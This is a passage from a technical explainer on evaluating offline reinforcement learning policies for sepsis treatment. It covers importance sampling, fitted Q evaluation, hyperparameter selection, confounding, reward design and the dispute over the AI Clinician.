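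The matching patients don't all count equally either. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the reweighted ones do:

effective sample size = ( Σᵢ wᵢ )² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all 180 matching patients have the same weight, the effective sample size is 180. But if nine of them once received a dose that clinicians give 4 percent of the time in that state, instead of one they give 80 percent of the time, those nine patients' weights are 20 times as large as the others', and the effective sample size falls to about 33.

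In a cohort where 6 percent of patients die, 180 patients would include about 11 deaths, and the 95 percent confidence interval for mortality would run from roughly 2.5 to 9.5 percent. That interval is too wide to distinguish a policy that saved one patient in every hundred from one that made no difference. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* uses weighted importance sampling to judge its BCQ policies and sets aside 15 percent of 18,573 patients for testing, or about 2,800. If all of them had 18 windows and the policy agreed with clinicians 80 percent of the time, about 50 would match throughout, and about three of those would die. Many stays are shorter, so more patients would match, but the estimate can still depend on a handful of deaths.

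### Softening the policy

A common remedy is to evaluate a slightly randomised version of the policy. It gives the recommended dose with probability 1 − ε and splits the remaining ε equally among the other doses, so a patient is no longer excluded from the estimate because a single recorded dose differs from the recommended one. Tang and Wiens use ε = 0.01 by default.

In the example with 80 percent agreement, if clinicians' other choices are spread evenly over the remaining 24 doses, the expected effective sample size rises from 180 to about 257 with ε = 0.01 and to about 3,360 with ε = 0.1. But a policy with ε = 0.1 follows its own recommendations through all 18 windows for only 15 percent of patients, so the more precise estimate is for a policy that nobody intends to use. At 50 percent agreement, the effective sample size is only about 1.4 even with ε = 0.1.

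### Why small changes look safer

Importance sampling is most precise for policies that stay close to what clinicians already do, and this can lead researchers to favor those policies. Suppose one policy agrees with clinicians 95 percent of the time and would lower mortality from 6 to 5.8 percent, while another agrees 80 percent of the time and would lower it to 5 percent. Even if both estimates are exactly right, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is about 6.5 percent mortality for the first policy and 8.2 percent for the second. A team that compares these upper limits will choose the first policy, although the second would lower mortality more.

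Raising BCQ's τ or CQL's α moves a policy closer to clinicians' choices and usually makes its value easier to estimate. A team that requires a large effective sample size will therefore tend to select overly conservative policies, even when the records contain plenty of evidence for an uncommon dose. The requirement is still reasonable, because the team can't tell whether the policies it excludes are better or worse.

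Choosing the policy with the highest estimate, regardless of the estimate's precision, is riskier. If only five patients match a policy that would double mortality to 12 percent, there is a 53 percent chance that all five survived. Weighted importance sampling would then estimate the policy's mortality as zero.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the multiplying ratios by training a new Q-network for a policy that is already fixed. The target for each recorded transition is

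r + γ · Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

Fitted Q evaluation uses the Q-learning target, but replaces the maximum Q-value with the Q-value of the dose the policy would choose. In each round, the algorithm computes targets for all transitions with the network from the previous round, then fits a new network to them. After H rounds, the Q-values cover H windows. If the only reward is for survival, the outcome of an 18-window stay therefore doesn't affect the Q-value of the first decision until round 18. The final estimate is the average Q-value of the doses the policy would choose in patients' first states.

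Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) treats each transition as separate evidence, so it can learn from a patient whose treatment matches the policy in only one time window. But it relies on bootstrapping, which means its training targets include its own estimates of the next state's value. If the policy would choose a dose in that next state that the records don't support, no recorded outcome can correct the estimate. This is the same extrapolation error that made ordinary Q-learning fail.

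FQE's target doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it doesn't itself select overestimated values. But the policy may have chosen a dose because one network overestimated its value. A second network with a similar design, trained on the same records, is likely to extrapolate in a similar way and repeat the overestimate, so the agreement between the two networks would wrongly appear to confirm it.

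Separate test records solve only part of this problem. In the invented dataset of 100 records, dose C looked perfect because the two patients who received it had perfect scores. FQE trained on those records also gives C a value of 1.00. Another 100 records from the same clinicians would probably include a few new patients on C, but there is a 13 percent chance that they would include none. No amount of further records from these clinicians would help estimate the value of dose D, which they never gave.

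Tang and Wiens clip the Q-values in the target to the range of possible returns, but an unsupported dose such as D can still get the highest value in that range.

Doubly robust methods combine a fitted Q-function with importance weights. Working backwards from the end of a record, one version computes

V(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · [ rₜ + γ · V(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where Q̂ is the fitted Q-function for the new policy and V̂ is its average over the doses the policy would choose. The bracket compares what happened after the recorded dose with what Q̂ predicted. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true value if either the weights or the Q-values are right. For a policy that disagrees with the clinician, however, ρₜ is zero and the formula reduces to V̂(sₜ). If the policy departs from the records often, the estimate is therefore mostly a Q-network's prediction again.

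### CQL's own estimate

CQL's learned values are proven to be a lower bound on the policy's true value only when the penalty weight α is far larger than the usual ones. A team can't tell from hospital records whether a particular α is large enough, because that depends on the true value they are trying to find. A learned value above the clinicians' survival rate therefore doesn't establish that the policy is safe. Kumar and colleagues could confirm that CQL underestimated returns on Hopper only because they could run the policies in the simulator.

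The bound can't be used to choose α either. On the invented dataset, CQL's average value for its own softmax policy rose as α fell, so choosing the α with the highest value would select the weakest penalty, where that value is least likely to be a lower bound.

The Q-values that learners assign to their own policies have also ranked policies badly in tests. Nie and colleagues trained 36 policies on Hopper datasets and selected the one with the highest Q-values on its training data. On the mixture of medium and expert data, the selected policy had a return of 328, while the best of the 36 had a return of 3,658. Selecting the policy with the lowest training error gave the same result.

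### Five estimators tested in EpiCare

A simulator lets researchers check the estimators themselves. Hargrave and colleagues estimated the value of their EpiCare policies from 131,072 simulated trial patients per disease, all held out of training, then compared the estimates with the policies' actual returns on new patients. They tested the four forms of importance sampling described above and a simple direct method, which uses a regression model to predict returns at each step. They did not test FQE.

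For each learning method, the table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over 32 trained policies, four for each of the eight diseases. Errors are on the scale where a perfect result is 100 and the simulated clinician scores about 39.

| Estimator | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.3 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted | 2.3 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
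| Per-decision | 2.3 | 112.8 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Direct method | 12.3 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

CQL actually outperformed the simulated clinician by about 39 points, so an error of 37.7 is nearly as large as the benefit the estimate is supposed to detect. The direct method was the least accurate for CQL and gave every CQL and DQN policy an estimate above 100, the highest possible return.

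The estimates were good for cloning and for AWAC, a method that imitates recorded actions with extra weight on the better ones. These two methods were the most likely to choose the recorded treatment. Hargrave and colleagues found that ranking the learning methods by how likely they were to repeat the recorded treatments gave almost the same order as ranking them by the estimators' average error. A good estimate is less useful for cloning, because a clone treats patients much as the trial did, so averaging the recorded patients' returns should give a fair estimate of its value.

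Even with this much data, the number of patients whose treatments match a policy's recommendations falls quickly with each step. If the trial had chosen evenly among the 16 treatments, a policy that recommends one treatment per visit would match about 8,200 of 131,072 patients on the first treatment, 512 on the first two and two on the first four. The records have at most eight steps, and an 18-window sepsis stay has more than twice as many.

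Weighted importance sampling gave the closest estimates for DQN and CQL, but it didn't help distinguish good CQL policies from worse ones. Across the 32 CQL policies, its estimates had a correlation of −0.33 with true returns, so policies with higher estimates tended to be slightly worse. For cloning, the correlation was 0.90. This comparison is a little unfair to CQL because its average returns on the eight diseases all fell between 75.6 and 80.0, and even a good estimator would struggle to rank such similar policies. These correlations don't measure how well an estimator can separate a good method from a bad one.

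Hargrave and colleagues report that all five estimators frequently gave values above 100. The standard weighted estimate is an average of observed returns, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. Either their version differs from the standard one or their claim about all five is too broad. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison for the other four estimators.

### Rankings that change with the estimator

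Researchers working with hospital records can't check their estimates in this way, and they don't all use the same estimator. Luo and colleagues list studies that evaluate treatment policies with weighted importance sampling, doubly robust methods or direct methods. Some also cap the largest weights, average over resampled patients, or both. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, while later teams on the same sepsis task used different doubly robust estimators.

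These methods estimate slightly different things. In the direct method that Luo and colleagues describe, the Q-values are those of the clinicians' policy, so the method estimates what would happen if the new policy chose one dose and clinicians chose all the later ones. Importance sampling estimates what would happen if the new policy made every decision. A policy whose doses work well only as a sequence could do badly under the direct method and well under importance sampling.

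To find out how much these choices matter, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They used 46 measurements for each window and death in hospital as the outcome, and excluded patients whose records had gaps. How well the algorithms appeared to perform varied significantly with the evaluation method and the task setup, including the reward. Under some combinations, a random policy scored higher than reinforcement learning.

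Such a result may mean that either the learned policy or the evaluation is poor. Giving sepsis patients random doses of fluid and vasopressor is so clearly dangerous that there is reason to suspect the evaluation, and its weights could be the problem. A policy that chooses evenly among 25 doses gives each one a probability of 4 percent. Dividing that by the clinicians' probability of giving the recorded dose produces a ratio of 0.05 if they gave it 80 percent of the time, but 4 if they gave it only 1 percent of the time. The estimate then depends mostly on the few patients whose doctors repeatedly made unusual choices, and a few good outcomes among them can make random treatment look excellent.

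Luo and colleagues want every study to include naive baselines, such as a random policy, and supervised ones, such as a behaviour clone. A random policy tests the evaluation as much as the algorithm, because if it scores well, readers have little reason to believe the other scores. A behaviour clone's estimated value should be close to the clinicians' actual results, so a large gap suggests an error in the behaviour model or the estimator.

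The choice of estimator also affects the evidence for CQL. According to Luo and colleagues, Nambiar and colleagues used weighted importance sampling when they compared CQL with Double DQN. CQL's recommendations agreed more often with clinical practice, so its estimate probably drew on more patients than Double DQN's. That would make Double DQN's estimate noisier, and the noise could have favoured either method.

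### Choosing τ, α and when to stop

A team that trains BCQ with several thresholds, or CQL with several penalty weights, has to choose one of the resulting policies. Varying the length of training adds more candidates. In EpiCare, where Hargrave and colleagues could check each choice in the simulator, training had to stop much earlier than published settings suggested for some methods, including CQL. With hospital records, the team has to rely on off-policy evaluation, and errors in those estimates affect its choice.

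Testing on the training records does not solve the problem. On the invented dataset, the weighted estimate for a policy that always gives one dose is the average score of the patients who received that dose. BCQ had already learned these averages as its Q-values, so choosing τ by the highest estimate would lead to recommending C because of two patients. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the lower ends of rough 95 percent intervals are 0.63 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.58 for C. A team that chose τ by the highest lower end would pick a value that allows B but not C.

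Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator to study how to choose settings for training policies. The simulator has eight treatments, one for each combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients, varying the network size, learning rate and number of training rounds. They used another 10,000 patients to evaluate the policies, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They then compared each estimator's ranking of the 96 policies with the true ranking, using rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical.

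| Basis for ranking the policies | Rank correlation with true performance |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| A simulator learned from the data | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own Q-values or training error | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combines. All the estimators usually placed a near-best policy in their top five, even when they didn't rank it first.

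FQE takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate series of networks for every candidate policy. Evaluating 96 policies with 20 rounds each takes 1,920 networks. Tang and Wiens suggest using weighted importance sampling to pick a shortlist, then applying FQE only to the policies on it. A shortlist of 24 gave results about as good as running FQE on all 96, or better, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The shortlist became less reliable when only 500 patients were available for evaluation.

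These results look much better than EpiCare's, partly because the task was easier. The 96 policies ranged from harmful to good, which made them easier to rank than 32 CQL policies with similar returns. The training patients also received treatments at random, so every treatment was well represented and extrapolation error was unlikely. The policies came from ordinary Q-learning, without BCQ's threshold or CQL's penalty. Tang and Wiens expect their approach to help choose settings for methods like BCQ and CQL too, if the evaluation also guards against unsupported actions, for example by disallowing rare ones.

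### Splitting the records more than once

Nie and colleagues examined another source of error, the way a team divides its records into a training set and a test set. They illustrate it with a chain of six states in which only one of 64 possible paths leads to the large reward. Of 200 records made by random choices, about three follow that path. A single random split into halves puts all three in the same half 24.6 percent of the time. Then either the training set has no example of the best path, or the test set has no evidence that the path is good. The same problem would arise with a rare but effective dose that had three successful patients.

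Their remedy is to split the records in half at random several times. For each split, they train a policy with every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and estimate that policy's value on the other. They then pick the combination with the highest average estimate across the splits and use it to train the final policy on the full dataset. They tested 540 combinations on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, using weighted importance sampling to estimate each policy's value.

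| How the combination was chosen | True return of the final policy |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | −1.92 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.74 |
| Two random splits | 2.40 |
| Five random splits | 6.75 |
| Best combination available | 7.86 |

Five-fold cross-validation did worst here because each test set contains only a fifth of the patients, and weighted importance sampling needs many patients to find enough whose recorded treatments match the policy's. Repeatedly splitting the data in half keeps the test sets large. The advantage of this method shrank with 5,000 patients but did not disappear.

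For BCQ alone, the pipeline selected a combination that scored 5.98, better than 94 percent of the BCQ combinations. Repeated splits can therefore find good settings for BCQ in this simulator. The study did not test CQL on the sepsis task, so it gives no comparable evidence about α.

The final policies' scores depended heavily on the estimator. Nie and colleagues replaced weighted importance sampling with eight versions of FQE that differed only in network size, learning rate and training length. The final policies scored between 2.84 and −75.54, and seven of the eight scores were negative. The team also couldn't check its choice of FQE settings.

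This is nearly the opposite of what Tang and Wiens found, although both teams used versions of the same simulator. Nie and colleagues hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes from the policy, so the visible state no longer met the Markov assumption that FQE relies on. They also used far fewer patients, whose treatment was nearly optimal with 5 percent random choices. Hospital records are more like this version, because clinicians don't treat patients at random and no database describes a patient completely. FQE's first place in Tang and Wiens's easier test is therefore weak support for relying on it in a hospital.

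Training the final policy on all the records usually improves it, but leaves no unused patients for estimating its value. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline produces a policy without an accurate estimate of its performance. The average score from the selection stage is not a reliable substitute, because the winner's score in 540 noisy comparisons is probably due partly to luck. A team that also wants an estimate must set aside some patients from the start and use them only once.

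### Evaluation in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use the older estimators, but some report more about the evidence behind their estimates. Two from 2026, Chun's comparison on vasopressor records and the medical benchmark with a guarded version of CQL, measure support in the data separately from value. This can help readers see when a favorable estimate comes mainly from extrapolation.

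The same error can still affect both training and evaluation. This could be a problem in Sun and Tang's study, which used one nearest-neighbour model for both. If such a model overestimates how often clinicians give a rare dose, the dose can pass BCQ's threshold, and the patients who received it can then get too little weight in the estimate. A second behaviour model, fitted separately on other patients, would make the evaluation more independent of training.

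Window length also affects the estimate. Over 72 hours, a policy that makes hourly decisions has to match the clinician 72 times. To keep 180 of 10,000 patients, it would need to agree with the clinician in about 94.6 percent of windows, compared with 80 percent for four-hour windows. Clinicians change doses less often from one hour to the next, so agreement per window may well be higher, but anyone comparing window lengths by importance sampling still has to report the effective sample size for each.

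## Faults in clinical records that neither method corrects

BCQ and CQL guard against choosing doses that appear in few records. But the Q-value of a dose that hundreds of patients received can still be badly wrong if the records omit why doctors chose it, obscure the order of events, or count the wrong outcome as success. No setting of τ or α corrects these errors, and off-policy evaluation on the same records usually repeats them.

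### Unmeasured confounding

An unmeasured confounder is a factor missing from the records that affects both the treatment choice and the outcome. Severity of illness is a common one. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so an analysis that ignores severity can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

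Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but 500 are severely ill and 500 mildly ill. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside and give a high dose to 80 percent of the severely ill patients and 20 percent of the mildly ill ones.

| | Severe | Mild | Both groups, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the low dose | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Patients on the high dose | 400 | 100 | 500 |
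| Survival on the low dose | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Survival on the high dose | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The high dose is better for both groups. But the records combine the groups, and they show 59 percent survival on the high dose and 80 percent on the low one, because most patients on the high dose were severely ill.

Both methods choose the low dose. Each dose has half the records, so both doses pass BCQ's rule at any τ below 1, and BCQ picks the low dose because it has the higher Q-value. CQL's penalty pulls the two Q-values closer together but doesn't reverse their order at any α. BCQ's target for the previous window is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. However, only 65 percent of patients would survive if everyone got the low dose, compared with 72.5 percent if everyone got the high dose.

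Importance sampling also wrongly values the low-dose policy at 0.80, with an effective sample size of 500. A hundred times as many records would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. If the records included severity, reweighting would give the correct values of 0.65 and 0.725 for the two doses, but the effective sample size for each would be only 320, so the correct estimates would look less precise than the wrong one.

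The best remedy is to record the information doctors act on, but no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what guides their decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) mentions visual impressions, conversations with patients and undiagnosed heart failure, which hospital databases don't reliably contain. Treatments outside the 25 actions can also confound the results. If doctors who start vasopressors early also tend to give antibiotics early, the value Q-learning estimates for early vasopressors may include the benefit of the antibiotics.

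### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues extend Paul Rosenbaum's model, which limits how much such a confounder can change the odds of receiving a treatment.

In the invented records, 205 of the 305 patients who died had received the high dose and 100 the low one, so their odds of a high dose were 2.05. Of the 695 survivors, 295 had received the high dose and 400 the low one, for odds of 0.74. If the dose made no difference to anyone, a hidden factor would have to change the odds of a high dose by at least 2.05 / 0.74, or about 2.8 times, to produce these records. In the example, the odds are 0.25 for mild patients and 4 for severe ones, so severity changes them 16-fold. A team that knew only the recorded totals could ask clinicians whether anything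 unrecorded might change the odds by a factor of 2.8. If so, the team cannot conclude from the records that the low dose is better.

Hidden confounding is much harder to handle when decisions are repeated, because the errors multiply. If a hidden factor makes the recorded dose 5 percent more likely in each of 18 windows than the behaviour model estimates, the patient's importance weight is wrong by a factor of about 2.4. Namkoong and colleagues show that when confounding can affect every decision, its effect on an estimate can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

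Researchers can get more useful bounds on a policy's value by assuming that unrecorded confounding affects only one decision. In one sepsis example, they compare two policies that differ only in whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival. They assume that unrecorded conditions may influence that choice, but that later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations, their method gave informative bounds for such cases, while a simpler bound became too wide to be useful with hardly any confounding. The assumption is less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, because doctors adjust those doses for days based on what they see at the bedside.

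Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, build the doubt into CQL itself. They train several models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about a hidden factor, and measure how much the models disagree about an action's value. They call this disagreement delphic uncertainty. Unlike the uncertainty from having too few patients, it remains even with unlimited data. The method subtracts it from the target:

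new target(s, a) = target(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is the variance of the estimated value across the models and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On the invented records, the low and high doses have values of 0.80 and 0.59 under a model in which severity doesn't matter, and 0.65 and 0.725 under a model with the hidden groups described above. Both models fit the recorded totals exactly. The variance across the two models is 0.0056 for the low dose and 0.0046 for the high one, so λ would have to be nearly 200 to change the choice, and a λ that large would push both values below zero. The penalty works better when one action's value is much more uncertain than another's, but it can't determine which model is true.

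Pace and colleagues report that their approach improved offline learning on a simulated sepsis task and on hospital records. In their model, the hidden factor is fixed throughout a patient's stay, which suits an unrecorded chronic disease better than a change in the patient's appearance from hour to hour.

### Incomplete patient state

Missing information can distort Q-values even when it didn't influence doctors' choices. Suppose doctors randomly give patients with low blood pressure either a small or a large volume of fluid, and both restore the pressure by the next window. The large volume also leaves fluid in the tissues, which the records don't show, and lowers later survival from 90 to 80 percent. If the state contains only blood pressure, both groups arrive in the same next state, with an average survival of 85 percent. Apart from discounting, that average becomes the target for both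 volumes, so Q-learning assigns them the same value. Comparing the final outcomes would reveal the difference, but bootstrapping uses the value of the shared state instead.

BCQ and CQL both use that target. Adding the total fluid given so far to the state would fix this case, but a researcher has to know that the total matters. For vasopressors, Gottesman and colleagues say that whether the state should contain the last dose, the total dose or every dose depends on the clinical problem.

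One study tested how much the definition of a patient's state affects the learned policy. The researchers sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. On average, the repeats recommended the same treatment as the first policy only 26 percent of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 percent. Two random choices among 25 doses would agree 4 percent of the time. Some disagreements may involve doses with almost equal values, but a doctor would have good reason to distrust advice that depends on a clustering algorithm's random starting point.

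A recurrent network can retain more of a patient's history. Sun and Tang train theirs to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. Such a network can recover a trend or an earlier dose, but not a fact that nobody recorded. It may also lose a feature that barely helps predict measurements, even if that feature matters for choosing a treatment.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a review, describes a test in which Oberst and Sontag hid glucose and diabetes status from a policy for simulated sepsis patients. Comparison with the simulator's true results showed that off-policy evaluation could be too optimistic. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same simulator but hides diabetes status for about a quarter of patients. Its evaluation method uses other measurements as indirect evidence about the missing information, which can work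 only if the records contain measurements closely enough related to it.

### Events merged within a window

Longer windows can hide information that the hospital recorded. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the AI Clinician for its 4-hour windows. A vasopressor can restore mean arterial pressure almost at once after a sharp drop. If the hourly readings are 78, 50, 72 and 80 mmHg, their average is 70, above the usual target of 65. The merged record then pairs normal pressure with a vasopressor, and an algorithm may learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

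Pairing each state with the next window's doses, as Sun and Tang do, only partly solves this. If the patient's blood pressure drops after the state's window ends, the doctor reacts to a change that the state doesn't include. The drop affects both the dose and the outcome, so it becomes an unmeasured confounder even though it is in the original database.

Komorowski and colleagues conceded in their reply that 4-hour windows are "quite coarse" and described them as an initial compromise between having enough data and capturing sudden changes. Shorter windows catch more of those changes, but many contain no new laboratory results, and errors in the Q-values can build up over more steps.

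### The time-step study

Sun and Tang tested this compromise in November 2025 by training BCQ with windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They used the same stays for every window length, with 70 percent for training and 15 percent each for validation and testing. They scaled the fluid levels to the window, so level 1 always meant less than 125 mL per hour. Each time, they trained BCQ with a nearest-neighbour behaviour model and with a neural one, using eight probability cutoffs and five random seeds.

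Policies with different window lengths are hard to compare because they make different numbers of decisions, so Sun and Tang tested every policy on data in all four window lengths. On 1-hour data, a 4-hour policy keeps the same dose level for four windows. On 4-hour data, a 1-hour policy chooses a level for the first hour, and Sun and Tang assume it repeats this choice for the other three because the merged data contain no states in between. The 1-hour policy therefore can't react to changes within the four hours, although reacting to such changes is the main reason to use shorter windows.

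For each combination, the selected policy was the one with the highest validation estimate among those above a minimum effective sample size. The table shows weighted importance sampling estimates of the survival percentage on 1-hour test data, where the clinicians' score is 94.09.

| Policy's window | Nearest-neighbour model: survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Neural model: survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
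|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47–97.90) | 48 | 95.69 (94.19–96.83) | 160 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12–97.98) | 47 | 93.83 (90.76–96.96) | 68 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03–99.39) | 26 | 90.62 (87.40–95.23) | 30 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60–96.42) | 50 | 96.35 (93.75–98.92) | 16 |

Across all the tests, 7 of the 32 value estimates for nearest-neighbour policies fell below the clinicians' score, compared with 12 of 32 for neural policies. Effective sample size fell below the chosen minimum in 2 of 16 cases for nearest-neighbour policies and 9 of 16 for neural ones.

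Sun and Tang prefer 1-hour and 2-hour windows, but the evidence for this preference is weak. The highest estimate in the table is for a 4-hour policy, though it is based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. All the intervals for the nearest-neighbour policies overlap, and only two of the eight intervals in the table lie entirely above the clinicians' score, by at most 0.1 points. On 4-hour data, the nearest-neighbour policies with 1-hour, 2-hour and 4-hour windows scored between 94.87 and 94.92, and their fitted Q evaluation (FQE) scores were identical. Several of the study's FQE scores also lie outside their own published 95 percent intervals, including a score of 94.38 with an interval from 94.69 to 94.90.

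The comparison of behaviour models is also uncertain. Sun and Tang evaluated both kinds of policy with the nearest-neighbour model because the neural one gave low effective sample sizes. They also chose the minimum sample sizes by hand, with different values for the two kinds of policy, which they say could bias the results. Requiring every stay to appear at all four window lengths excluded patients with less than 8 hours of data. Many of the selected policies' doses were very different from the clinicians', which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical use.

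The study did not test CQL. Its estimates also could not show whether shorter windows reduce confounding, because importance sampling assumes that each state already contains every shared cause of the dose and the outcome.

### Rewards that stand in for health

An error in the reward goes directly into the Q-learning target. Suppose 92 percent of patients on treatment A leave hospital alive but 80 percent are alive after 90 days, while for treatment B the figures are 90 and 84 percent. A reward for survival at discharge favours A and a reward for 90-day survival favours B, and more records would only make each choice more certain.

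Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for rewarding only long-term survival. They argued that without a reward for adequate blood pressure, it couldn't learn the basic relationship between low pressure and the need for fluid or vasopressors. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality. They also said that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure or urine output, and that the excess can harm organs later.

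A 90-day outcome is closer to what patients care about, but much of what affects it happens after intensive care. On clinical advice, Luo and colleagues used death in hospital instead, to strengthen the link between treatment and outcome. This choice makes the effect of a dose easier to detect but ignores deaths after discharge.

Rewards for intermediate progress can also have faults. The sepsis reward with a tanh term gives −2 · tanh(change in lactate) in each window. If lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one window, the patient loses about 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four windows, the patient gains 4 × 1.52, or about 6.1 points. Before discounting, this patient ends up about 4 points ahead of one whose lactate stayed at 2, a large difference when survival earns only 15. Making the reward proportional to the change would remove this flaw, because without discounting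 a rise and an equal fall would cancel out. A team can also train policies on different rewards and compare them on the same outcome, such as 90-day survival.

### Different hospitals and years

A policy's Q-values depend on the patients, doctors and equipment that produced the records. In the confounding example, suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same drug effects, but its doctors give the high dose to half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones. Its records would show 72.5 percent survival on the high dose and 65 percent on the low one, so BCQ and CQL would now choose the high dose. A conflict between hospitals can therefore suggest confounding. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is none, because doctors everywhere tend to give sicker patients more treatment.

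Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-III and tested it on eRI, a much larger multi-hospital database from Philips Healthcare. Jeter and colleagues noted that mortality in MIMIC-III nearly doubled among patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended, but the same shortfall made no apparent difference in eRI. They also questioned the quality of eRI because only 2.3 percent of its data reached the final analysis.

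Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, compared with 80,257 in eRI, so its curve was noisier. They had excluded hospitals that didn't reliably record infusion rates, and had found more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. They also pointed out that the curves use each patient's average difference from the recommended dose, so one litre too much followed by one litre too little counts as perfect agreement.

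Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already found a more basic problem with such curves. Mortality was also lowest near a dose difference of zero for a random policy and for one that never gave treatment. Sicker patients received larger doses, and most recommended doses were so small on the chart's scale that the difference was close to the dose actually given. Similar curves in both databases would therefore have been poor evidence that the policy worked.

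Clinical records also become outdated. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, four years before the current definition of sepsis was introduced. Testing on later patients can reveal a change, and retraining on them can update the Q-values, but one hospital's recent records alone contain fewer examples of rare doses.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues objected that, in the AI Clinician's own evaluation, a policy of giving no patient any fluid or vasopressor usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighted importance sampling had kept only the patients who received neither drug, and that these were the healthiest. They added that this couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because its policy gave more vasopressor than the doctors did.

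The reply explains the zero-drug result but doesn't establish that the AI Clinician's own score is reliable, because the few patients whose doses match its recommendations may be unusual in other ways. In a similar experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for the whole cohort.

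Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, using 1-hour windows and 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. They showed one patient whose pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and that one patient proves little. They also found it odd that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours, and suggested that external factors probably explained it. If so, the model's data may not have included the reasons for the doctors' decision.

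Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy to show that their model of patients' progress was sound. Predicted mortality was 22.47 percent, and actual mortality was 22.5 percent. But a confounded model can also pass this test. In the invented example, a model that omits severity predicts survival under the doctors' own choices exactly, at 69.5 percent, but still selects the wrong dose.

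Jeter and colleagues also considered it harmful to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and suspected that the system had learned to do so because of the long windows. Komorowski and colleagues defended a strategy of less fluid and more frequent low-dose vasopressors, citing a randomised trial in which earlier norepinephrine improved control of shock. That trial treated patients with septic shock, so it supports earlier treatment for them but doesn't show whether patients with normal blood pressure would benefit. Retraining the AI Clinician with BCQ or CQL on the same 4-hour records wouldn't show this either, because the system already avoided rarely recorded doses, much as BCQ does.

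## What must be shown before a learned policy guides care

A policy can score well on old records because of an unrecorded cause or a badly chosen reward, and reanalysing the same records usually won't reveal the mistake. A team therefore needs new evidence, which it usually gathers in four steps: it tests the policy on another hospital's records, runs it during care without showing clinicians the output, shows clinicians the recommendations but lets them refuse, and runs a randomised trial.

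### Another hospital's records

Testing a policy on records from other hospitals puts no patient at risk. It shows whether the policy depends on one hospital's habits and whether its first score was partly luck. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025), Desman, Hong and colleagues trained 200 models of an insulin policy on heart-surgery patients from MIMIC-IV and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on 920 test patients. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) scored it 1.29 points above the clinicians on those patients, but only 0.39 points above them on 649 patients from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the drop. Selection probably explains some of it too, because the model was chosen using the 920 test patients and not the eICU patients.

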